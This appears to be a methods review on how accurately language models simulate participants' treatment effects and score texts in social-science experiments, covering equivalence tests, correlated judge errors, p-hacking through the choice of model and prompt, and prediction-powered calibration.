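How damaging the second ratio is depends on how Li and Ji fitted the regressions, which they describe in two different ways. Their methods section says they fitted a separate regression for each experimental condition. Those regressions would have used the answers of treated participants, which the basic prompt did not give the language models, so it would be no surprise that the regressions were more accurate. A note in the supplement instead describes demographic regressions fitted to all conditions together. If those contained no term for the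 intervention, they would predict almost the same average in every condition, as if no intervention worked. In that case, the language models would have been more accurate if they had also predicted no effects.

Noise in the human data also accounts for part of the regressions' error. The experiment had only about 80 people per condition in each country. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would put a country's measured effect about 2.5 points from its true effect on average. For belief in climate change, the regressions missed by 3.0 points, so a better method could have reduced the error only slightly. The language models missed by 6.5 to 12.5 points, which noise alone can't explain.

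The study also found that, across countries, individual error and treatment-effect error had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). The same noise in the human effects would weaken this correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. Still, a researcher could not use individual error to find the countries where simulated effects are reliable. For GPT-4o mini, the ten countries with the smallest individual errors and the ten with the smallest treatment-effect errors had three in common, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

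#### Choosing a prompt by the wrong criterion

A researcher without experimental results might reasonably choose the prompt that best predicts the answers of untreated people. Li and Ji tried this with five prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. The prompt that predicted best included the answers of six similar people from the same country. In the full data, all three models also had their smallest individual-level errors with this prompt.

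But it increased the treatment-effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. This happened even though the six people came from the same experimental condition as the simulated participant, so the prompts for treated participants contained real answers from treated people.

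Another prompt had the model infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering the questions. This prompt reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its effect on individual error was mixed, so it was not consistently better by the selection criterion.

The choice of prompt also explained little of the variation in individual error: less than 1%, compared with 93% to 95% for which of the three outcomes the model was predicting. But the prompt and its interactions accounted for 21% to 65% of the variation in treatment-effect error.

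#### Attitudes and behavior

Li and Ji attribute part of the problem to how the models relate attitudes to behavior. In people, belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11, since many who worry about the climate do little about it. In GPT-4o mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values. If a model infers behavior from attitudes, an intervention that changes attitudes will appear to change behavior too.

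Li and Ji tested this by editing the texts of three interventions. One edited version said that 99% of scientists attribute climate change mainly to natural cycles instead of human activity. Reversing the argument generally lowered the simulated effects on belief and policy support, as it should, but the simulated effects on action changed in no consistent direction.

Telling GPT-4o mini to infer views and behavior separately increased the error for action in all three interventions, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Telling it that behavior usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error by 2.1 points for one intervention, hardly changed it for another and increased it by 8.1 points for the third.

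The tight link between attitudes and behavior therefore can't be the whole explanation. The prompt about values is further evidence against this explanation, because it produced both the tightest link and the most accurate treatment effects.

The treatment text may also lead a model to assume a different background for each condition. For real participants, random assignment keeps the background the same on average. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a simulation by Gui and Toubia in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model apparently inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were higher too, and its willingness to buy at first rose with the price.

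#### The two replications

Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries.

| Experiment | Prompt | Individual error | Treatment-effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
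| Disinformation | Six examples | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Disinformation | Values first | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Six examples | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Values first | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the largest individual error had the smallest treatment-effect error, and the difference was very large in the disinformation experiment. This supports the claim that individual error is a poor criterion for choosing a prompt.

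Other parts of the main result did not replicate. The six examples reduced both errors in the disinformation experiment but changed almost nothing in the consensus experiment. The language models did worse than the regressions on both errors in the disinformation experiment and about as well on both in the consensus experiment. The replications therefore show that the two errors can diverge, but not that the language models' treatment-effect errors are typically twice those of a regression.

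All three experiments concern the climate, and all three models are old or lightweight. Li and Ji acknowledge this and suggest testing larger models and models trained for simulation.

### Testing whether two effects agree

Hoq and Weninger report a partisan gap of 0.50 points for humans and 0.43 for GPT-5.2. They give no interval for the difference between the two gaps, so a reader can't tell whether the gaps really differ or by how much.

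Checking whether each effect is significant does not show whether the two effects differ. Suppose a label raises people's ratings by 0.4 points and a model's by 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.15. The human effect is significant (*p* = 0.008) and the model's is not (*p* = 0.18). But the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.21, so the data are compatible with equal effects. Conversely, the labels significantly affected both people and Llama, but the effect on Llama was about eight times as large.

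A direct test puts the human and the model ratings into one regression. With *L* equal to 1 if there was a label and *M* equal to 1 for the model's ratings,

$$\text{rating}=b_0+b_1L+b_2M+b_3LM+\text{error}$$

Here *b*₁ is the effect on people, and *b*₃ is the model's effect minus the human one. The confidence interval for *b*₃ shows how far apart the two effects could be. In its version of this analysis, *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) treats each person and their simulated counterpart as one cluster when calculating standard errors, because the two share the same characteristics.

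If *b*₃ is not significantly different from zero, the effects may agree or the data may be too noisy to tell. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter and calls this margin δ. With *E* for the estimated difference between the two effects and SE for its standard error, the effects count as equivalent at the 5% level if

$$|E|+1.645\,\text{SE}<\delta$$

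This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.

For GPT-5.2's partisan gap, *E* is about −0.07. If a difference of 0.2 points would matter and the standard error were 0.05, the left side would be 0.15 and the gaps would count as equivalent. If the standard error were 0.10, the left side would be 0.23 and the test would not show equivalence, although it would not show that the gaps differ either.

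*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) uses three verdicts. An estimate is supported if its interval lies inside the chosen margin, contradicted if it lies entirely outside, and unresolved if it crosses the boundary. Zerhoudi averaged six models' answers to survey questions and compared 14,388 simulated differences between countries with real survey results. With a margin of 10 percentage points and a 95% interval, 20% of the differences were supported, 32% contradicted and 48% unresolved. If the only verdicts were match and failure, the unresolved cases would have to be counted as one or the other. These differences are not treatment effects, but the same three verdicts can be applied to treatment effects.

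#### Passing by predicting no effect

When the human effect is small, an equivalence test can be too easy. Shao and colleagues point out that a model whose answers never respond to the treatment has an effect of zero. It passes whenever

$$|b_H|+1.645\,\text{SE}_H<\delta$$

where *b*<sub>H</sub> is the human effect and SE<sub>H</sub> its standard error. A researcher can calculate this before running any simulation. In the headline experiment, the labels' effect on people was only about *d* = 0.11. With precise enough data and a margin of 0.2, a model that ignored the labels would count as equivalent.

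Shao and colleagues reanalysed an archive of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects had correlated strongly with human ones. The correlation was 0.81 for the 156 contrasts the original researchers had hypotheses about. GPT-4 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations on 58 of those contrasts. A model that did not respond to the treatments but had the same amount of noise would have passed on about 61.

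GPT-4 passed the equivalence test on 16 contrasts where a prediction of zero failed, which is better evidence that it responded to the treatments. The unresponsive model would have done so 1.6 times on average. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting with every equivalence test whether a prediction of zero would also have passed.

The human data also limit how strict the test can be. An independent comparison can pass only if the margin is larger than 1.645 times the human standard error, no matter how many participants a researcher simulates. For an experiment with two equal groups and one answer per person, a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 540 people per group, and a margin of 0.2 requires 136.

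### Models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have rerun Hoq and Weninger's study or Li and Ji's with models from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two climate experiments. Both experiments compared people who read a fact about public opinion with people who did not. In the first, which had 4,003 American participants, the fact was that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. In the second, which had 3,361 participants in 11 countries, it was how many people in the participant's own country agree about climate change. The model answered as each participant under both conditions.

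The main outcome in both experiments was how willing people were to speak up or talk about climate change. In the American experiment, the message raised this willingness by 0.007 standard deviations among human participants and by 0.028 in Sonnet's answers. In the international experiment, the figures were 0.031 and 0.040. Sonnet passed both equivalence tests, which had a margin of 0.1, but a model whose answers were unaffected by the message would have passed too. In the American experiment, two open-weight models passed with small effects in the opposite direction.

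The American participants changed their beliefs about other people's views by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's answers changed by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The 90% interval for the difference between the two changes ran from −0.34 to −0.24, far outside the margin.

Sonnet did capture that people who had most underestimated public support changed their beliefs the most. The strength of this relationship was −0.182 in the human data and −0.162 in Sonnet's. The researchers singled out the average change in beliefs only after seeing the results, so it deserves a planned test. Even so, a current model matched an effect near zero and missed a large one in the same experiment.

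Ye and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller Qwen model on the 15 studies they had held out of Chiron's training. The four models got the direction of the effect right in 79% to 83% of comparisons. They did much worse where people had shown no significant effect, returning a null result in only 2 to 5 cases, compared with 14 for Chiron. The Qwen model's average error in Cohen's *d* was 0.80, well below those of the three frontier models.

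Sonnet's effect on beliefs was too small, whereas Ye and colleagues found effects that were too large. The difference may come partly from the units. Shao and colleagues divided every effect by the standard deviation of the human answers. For their simulations, Ye and colleagues calculated Cohen's *d* with the standard deviation of the model's own answers, which is usually too small. In one pair of conditions, each of the three frontier models gave answers that did not vary. A model's *d* can therefore be inflated even when its answers change too little between conditions.

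### Many answers from one model

Standard tests can give tiny *p* values for a model's answers because they count each answer as a separate participant. Lin explains that answers from the same model share its parameters and training, so they are not independent the way different people's answers are. Treating them as independent overstates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

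Hoq and Weninger's design illustrates the problem. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model gives practically the same answer to the same prompt each time, so two participants with the same description add two copies of one answer. If the descriptions had included only political affiliation, there would have been just 126 different prompts (21 headlines × 3 affiliations × 2 conditions), and the roughly 11,000 simulated ratings would have been copies of 126 answers. The actual descriptions often contained more detail, so there was less duplication. But an analysis that treats the 11,000 ratings as independent, as this one appears to, gives a *p* value of about 0.001 for an effect as small as Gemma's.

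When several answers come from each prompt, a standard formula shows roughly how many independent answers they are worth. For *m* prompts with *k* answers each,

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between prompts. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play a repeated cooperation game as 16 different characters, six times per condition. With between 86% and 96% of the variation between characters, the 96 games per condition were worth only about 16 to 18 independent ones. Under other statistical assumptions the share was 47% to 71%, which would make them worth 21 to 29.

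Average cooperation in the simulation fell within a broad human range in three of four conditions. But the 95% interval for the effect of making the game more likely to continue ran from −0.17 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves both the size and the direction of that effect uncertain.

The formula applies to averages. If the same characters appear in both conditions, their stable differences cancel, and the precision of the estimated treatment effect depends on how much the effect varies between characters. In either case, the number of different characters matters more than the number of answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin's practical companion to the review, advises counting distinct prompts or separate runs of the model as the units of analysis. It also warns, as Lang and colleagues do, against using simulated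 data for power analysis, because the resulting sample sizes would be far too small.

A *p* value computed from simulated data, even a correct one, tests for an effect on the model's responses, not on people's. In the American climate experiment, the 95% interval for the effect on willingness to speak up was 0.023 to 0.032 among participants simulated by Sonnet, clearly above zero. Among about as many human participants, it was −0.05 to 0.06, which includes zero. Simulating more participants would narrow only the Sonnet interval.

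Using several models does not fully solve the problem either. In Zerhoudi's study, 58% of the variance in the six models' errors was common to all of them. Much of this shared error was the same in every country, so it canceled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. But shared errors that differed between countries made up 21% of the total variance, and these still bias a comparison.

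## Experiments whose outcome is a text scored by a model

In many experiments, participants write something, such as an essay or an explanation, and the researchers score it. Using a model to score these texts is easier than using one to simulate participants, because any effect of the treatment on the writers is already in the texts. The model only has to apply the same standard in both conditions. But because the treatment changes the texts, a model that misjudges one kind of text more than another will introduce differential error.

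### One inaccurate scorer and two accurate ones

Yang and Wang illustrate the problem with a simulated drug study. Half of 10,000 patients receive a new antibiotic and half an older drug, and the researchers want to know whose medical notes mention a side effect, such as a rash, more often. The probability *P* that a note mentions one follows

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-1+X_1+X_2$$

where *X*₁ is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the older one, and *X*₂ stands for the length of the hospital stay. The drug's true coefficient is therefore 1.0. In percentages, about 50% of notes mention a side effect with the new drug and 30% with the older one.

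Three simulated annotators then label the notes. The last column follows from their error rates.

| Annotator | Mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient | Notes labeled as mentioning a side effect (new drug, older drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets a random 15% of notes wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 | 50%, 36% |
| 2 | Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the older one | 93.6% | 0.37 | 38%, 30% |
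| 3 | Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the older one | 93.8% | 1.43 | 49%, 21% |

Annotator 1 makes more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, yet its estimate is the closest to the truth. Annotators 2 and 3 can't be told apart by their accuracy, but Annotator 2 makes the new drug look much safer than it is, and Annotator 3 makes it look more dangerous. Annotator 2 fails in the same way as the judge in Schultzberg's example, which recognised fewer of the good answers from one version of a product. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to make the point, so the simulation can't show how often real models behave like this.

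### Essays from a literacy trial

Yang and Wang tested real models by rescoring the texts from a randomized trial that Kim, Relyea and colleagues published in 2021. The trial involved 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils at 30 American schools. The treated pupils had lessons on science and social studies topics, meant to build their vocabulary and background knowledge. Trained raters scored the pupils' argumentative essays for the quality of their claim, evidence and conclusion. The lessons improved the social studies essays, with an effect size of 0.44.

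Yang and Wang gave the essays and the rubric to eight open-weight models and repeated the original regression with each model's scores. The effect was positive and statistically significant for all eight, so its direction replicated every time. But the effects ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B, all smaller than the human figure of 0.44. For the science essays, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. A school district deciding whether the lessons were worth their cost might well decide differently if the effect were 0.19 rather than 0.44.

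Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with human scores, at 0.73, but Gemma came closest to the human effect with a correlation of 0.65. Random scoring error can explain part of the shortfall from the human effect. If these effects are in standard deviations, as is usual in education research, random error shrinks them in proportion to the correlation, which would give about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma's effect was higher, at 0.35, so it may have come closest partly because its errors happened to favor the treated pupils.

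*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) reports another analysis of the same trial, in which ChatGPT scored 5,294 of the essays. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.58 in the control group and 0.62 in the treated group, which suggests that it scored both groups about equally well. But the group averages imply that it scored the control essays about 0.83 points higher than the human scorers did, and the treated essays only 0.72 points higher. This differential error of about 0.1 points reduces the estimated effect of the lessons from 0.33 points to about 0.23. The difference between the groups is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this calculation ignores the similarity between pupils at the same school.

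Mozer and colleagues also divided each group's essays into four bands by ChatGPT's score. ChatGPT overrated control essays by 0.10 points more than treated essays in the lowest band, and by 0.24 points more in each of the other three. Human raters therefore gave higher scores, on average, to treated essays than to control essays with the same ChatGPT score, which violates the Prentice criterion. Perhaps the lessons improved something that affected human ratings but not ChatGPT's, such as factual accuracy.

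Researchers can look for such blind spots by editing texts and scoring them again. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports such a test of a scoring system that uses GPT-5 models. Spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure had little effect on the scores, but duplicated passages lowered them. With that system, a treatment that led participants to repeat themselves could cause differential error, but one that only improved their spelling probably would not.

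### Good and bad news on Russian television

In Yang and Wang's other re-analysis, the choice of model could reverse the finding. Rozenas and Stukal had studied economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. They had crowd workers record whether fragments of the reports attributed the news to Russian officials. The estimated probability of such an attribution was about 24 percentage points higher for good news than for bad. This supported their theory that state media credit the country's politicians with successes and blame failures on outside forces.

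The difference was also positive and significant with labels from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. With labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, the difference was negative, which would mean that the network mostly mentions officials when the news is bad. Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, so success in one study did not carry over to the other. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B gave different labels to half of the fragments. Across all pairs of annotators, the share of fragments labeled differently ranged from 29% to 66%.

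This study was observational, since nobody assigned the news to be good or bad, but differential error distorts any comparison of two groups of texts in the same way. The human labels are also a less reliable benchmark here than in the literacy trial, because whether a report implicitly credits an official is open to interpretation and crowd workers are not experts. Still, models that give opposite signs for the same fragments can't all be right, whatever the correct labels are.

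### How often honest researchers would go wrong

Two re-analyses are too few to show how common such failures are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as detecting humor or classifying a text's ideology, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether the British Conservative Party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than the Labour Party's. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt.

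The term "LLM hacking" alludes to *p*-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. But Baumann and colleagues use it for honest mistakes too. Their main measure is the risk for a researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt at random:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{false effects}+\text{missed effects}+\text{reversed effects}}{2}$$

False effects are given as a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, while missed and reversed effects are given as shares of the hypotheses for which they do show one.

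| Source of the labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The risk ranges from 31% for the best model to 50% for the smallest ones, which is no better than the score for labels that never produced a significant result. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but GPT-4o produced false effects as often as a model with one billion parameters. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the effect was usually wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the human figure.

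These rates depend on some debatable choices. Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and take whether a result is statistically significant as the conclusion, so two nearly identical estimates with *p* values of 0.04 and 0.06 count as a contradiction. They acknowledge this and report that their results changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human-based estimates. However, they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the task easier for the models. The best models they tested are much weaker than those available in late 2026, and it isn't clear how much the risk has fallen since.

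#### Accuracy, effect size and *p* values

More accurate labels generally carried less risk, but the relationship was loose, with correlations ranging from −0.46 to almost zero across tasks. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels and equals 100% when every label is correct. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 93% but a risk of 50%.

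A rare label could produce this combination. If 5% of essays mention some topic, a model that labels every essay as not mentioning it still gets a weighted F1 of about 93%. But its labels would never show a difference between two groups of essays, which means a risk of 50%.

The risk also fell as effects grew, and it was highest for results near the significance threshold. When the *p* value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false effect in close to 70% of cases. Researchers without human labels can't calculate that *p* value, but errors were also most common when the *p* value from the model's labels was near 0.05, so they can treat a borderline result as a warning. Even a very small *p* value doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because it can also come from a large systematic error in the labels.

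Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find which of these factors best predicted a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors explained only about 15% of the variation, so most errors were hard to predict. Of the explained variation, accuracy accounted for 8%, distance from the significance threshold for 10%, and prompt style for less than 1%.

### Choosing a favorable model or prompt

A researcher who wants a particular result can try combinations of models and prompts until one produces it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, at least one combination produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, a choice a reviewer would hardly object to, a researcher could still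 invent an effect in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of attempts. With 18 models and five prompts there are 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. Real combinations are not independent, but the percentages still reflect how many chances a dishonest researcher gets more than how bad the labels are, so the honest risk is the better measure of the labels.

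Researchers usually guard against *p*-hacking by preregistering their analysis before they have the data. With a model, they can secretly run the whole analysis before preregistering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose committing to a prompt and then running it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards.

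They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none. The other was to judge from people's food diaries which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

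The diary result is less impressive than it looks. To produce a false effect, the model only had to choose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would fall short of that 69% of the time, so much of the apparent protection could come from chance results not repeating. The proposal would still stop a researcher from exploiting such results, but it offers little protection against an error that the old and new models share, because that error would recur and look like a successful replication.

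### A favorable case with three low-cost judges

Researchers without human labels often check a conclusion by repeating the judging with a model from another company. In a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well this works. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. Models judged the same pairs of answers, once in each order. The aim was to find out which of two systems users prefer overall, and the users' votes gave a statistically significant answer for 23 pairs of systems.

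Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached the users' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs, although they agreed only modestly with individual votes (Cohen's kappa of 0.27 and 0.30, respectively). This differs from the literacy trial, where correlations were fairly high but the effects were much too small. A single vote is a noisy measure of what users in general prefer, and averaging many votes removes much of that noise.

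GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, did far worse. It gave a significant result for only 14 pairs and was right about seven of them, no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are larger and more expensive, were right on 15 of 17 and 17 of 19. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

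Requiring two judges to agree helped only when one of them was poor. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant conclusion in eight of the 23 comparisons and were right in seven of them, but the other 15 comparisons were left without an answer. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree added nothing, because both made the same single error. A researcher without the users' votes could not have told these two situations apart.

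### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Suppose two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they are right 98.8% of the time when they agree. If their errors instead correlate at 0.56, both are right on 86% of items and both wrong on 6%. They are then right only 93.4% of the time when they agree, compared with 90% for one judge alone.

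*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better of two answers with an accuracy of 91% to 93%. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Weaker models' errors were less correlated, averaging 0.21 in a panel of ten made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each.

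Hossain and colleagues used this average correlation to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, with the same formula that applies to repeated answers from one model. The panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier models to about 1.4. Counting every vote of the ten as a separate observation therefore made differences look too certain. In up to 28% of the comparisons, a difference was significant when every vote was counted separately but not when each item was counted once.

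*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a firmer benchmark, with 100 human labels per item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made them worth about two independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

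The large number of human labels matters because a noisy label can make judges appear to share an error. If one Arena user votes for the worse answer, every competent judge will disagree with that user. Han and Kim found that their three low-cost judges all disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the comparisons they could decide, against 3.5% expected from independent judges, but the researchers can't tell how much of this is due to noise in the votes. They also cite an analysis by Arena in which users agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. Kohli's result is much harder to explain this way, although the majority was narrow on some items.

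Choosing models from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In a test closer to essay scoring, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, though noise in the human ratings contributes to that figure.

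Using a different kind of scorer does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which score texts against a rubric faster and more cheaply. The two kinds of model agreed with each other more than with human labels. The paper lists several possible reasons, including an overly literal reading of the rubric, a tendency to avoid the top levels, and disagreement among the human raters.

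Shared errors bias a treatment effect only if they differ between conditions. The literacy trial suggests that this can happen, since the scores from all eight models gave a smaller effect than the human scores did. The average of the eight estimates would therefore also have been too small.

### Which conclusions survive

Model scores preserve the direction of an effect if the effect is larger than the differential error. In the literacy trial, the effect in the human scores was about three times ChatGPT's differential error, so ChatGPT's scores gave the correct direction but not an accurate size.

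For yes-or-no labels, a researcher can calculate how bad the scoring would have to be to erase a finding. In the antibiotic study, 50% of notes mention a side effect with the new drug and 30% with the older one. An annotator who missed nothing in the older drug's notes would have to miss 40% of the side effects in the new drug's notes to erase the difference. If the true percentages were 32% and 30%, missing about 6% would be enough. Few competent models would miss 40% of one group's side effects and none of the other's, but a gap of 6 percentage points is plausible.

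Error that differs between conditions can also leave the direction of an effect intact if it points the same way as the effect. This probably helped Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two best judges in Han and Kim's study. The users ranked three Claude systems last among the nine. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored Anthropic's systems 10 to 11 percentage points lower than the users did, and scored Google's and OpenAI's higher. Their errors therefore tended to widen the gaps in the users' votes, which preserves the direction but exaggerates the size. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 25 points higher than the users did, enough to cancel or reverse many of those gaps. Haiku and Flash-Lite might have done worse with a different set of systems.

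The risk of a wrong conclusion also depends on the kind of judgment. In Baumann and colleagues' tasks, it was as low as 5% for detecting humor but exceeded 65% for some models when they classified ideology or how a text frames an issue. Close agreement among human annotators did not predict which tasks had a low risk, so a task that is easy for people isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

Hiding the condition from the model is sensible, but its average error may still differ between conditions because the texts themselves differ. Researchers can check this directly by comparing the model's average error in each condition, though this can take many human scores. In the literacy trial, people would have had to score about 600 essays from each group to estimate the difference in ChatGPT's average error to within 0.1 points, which is nearly a third of the effect.

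## Combining human and model judgments in one estimate

Researchers who collect human judgments to check a model's error can also use them to correct that error. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration and contrast it with the more common practice of arguing that model and human data are interchangeable.

### Interchangeability and calibration

Researchers who argue that model and human judgments are interchangeable first show that a model matches people on some tasks, then use it alone on related ones. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic, because a match on some tasks doesn't guarantee a match on others. Few researchers test whether the match carries over. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, and only one of those studies made the comparison on scenarios new to the model.

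Using the model alone would be safe if its training data contained none of the relevant materials and it met the moment condition, which requires every population average in the analysis to stay the same when the model's judgments replace human ones. Researchers usually can't check for leakage because most companies don't publish their training data. Researchers who could show that the averages stay the same would have little need to simulate the judgments.

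To calibrate model judgments, the researcher combines a sample of human judgments with a larger set of model judgments and uses the cases judged by both to estimate the model's error. This doesn't require the model to be accurate.

Hullman and colleagues still see a use for uncorrected simulations in exploratory research. When researchers search widely for an effect, most of their hypotheses are false, and small human pilot studies produce many false positives. Researchers can instead try out many designs cheaply on a model, then test the most promising ones with people. This carries less risk because they use the simulation only to choose what to test next. It may not save much effort, though, since many real effects are small and models tend to exaggerate effects. In one project, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both of its mistakes were on smaller effects.

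They recommend using calibrated estimates, whose assumptions are explicit, to confirm a hypothesis. A simulation could help researchers choose which of 20 credibility labels to study, but showing that the chosen label works requires human ratings.

### Correcting an average

The best-known calibration method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a researcher wants the average believability of a large collection of headlines. People rate a random 200 of them, one person per headline, and a model rates those 200 and another 2,000. With *y* for a human rating, *ŷ* for a model rating, *n* for the headlines rated by both and *N* for those rated only by the model, the estimate is

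$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)$$

The first term is the model's average over the 2,000 headlines, and the second is the average gap between human and model ratings on the 200. If the model averages 5.2 on the 2,000 and 5.1 on the 200, and people average 4.6 on the 200, the estimate is 5.2 − 0.5 = 4.7.

This is slightly higher than the human average of 4.6 because the model's ratings suggest that the 200 headlines were, by chance, a little less believable than the rest. The model's tendency to rate headlines too high cancels out because it affects both sets equally. Survey statisticians used the same formula, called the difference estimator, long before language models existed, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

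A weak model gives poor information about whether the sample was unusual, so a refined version gives its ratings a weight λ:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda=\bar{y}_n+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_N-\bar{\hat{y}}_n\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the *n* or *N* headlines. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the model is.

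### What a correlation is worth

The correlation ρ between single human and model ratings determines how much the model's ratings help. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate, as given by Chen, Guo and Li (2026) in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of single human ratings. People alone would give σ²/*n*, so dividing *n* by the expression in parentheses gives the effective sample size, which is the number of human ratings that would be equally precise. For ρ = 0.7, it is 200 / (1 − 0.49 × 0.909), or about 361. The table gives the effective sample size for 200 human and 2,000 further model ratings. The last column assumes that human and model ratings have the same spread.

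| Correlation | With the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 | 105 |
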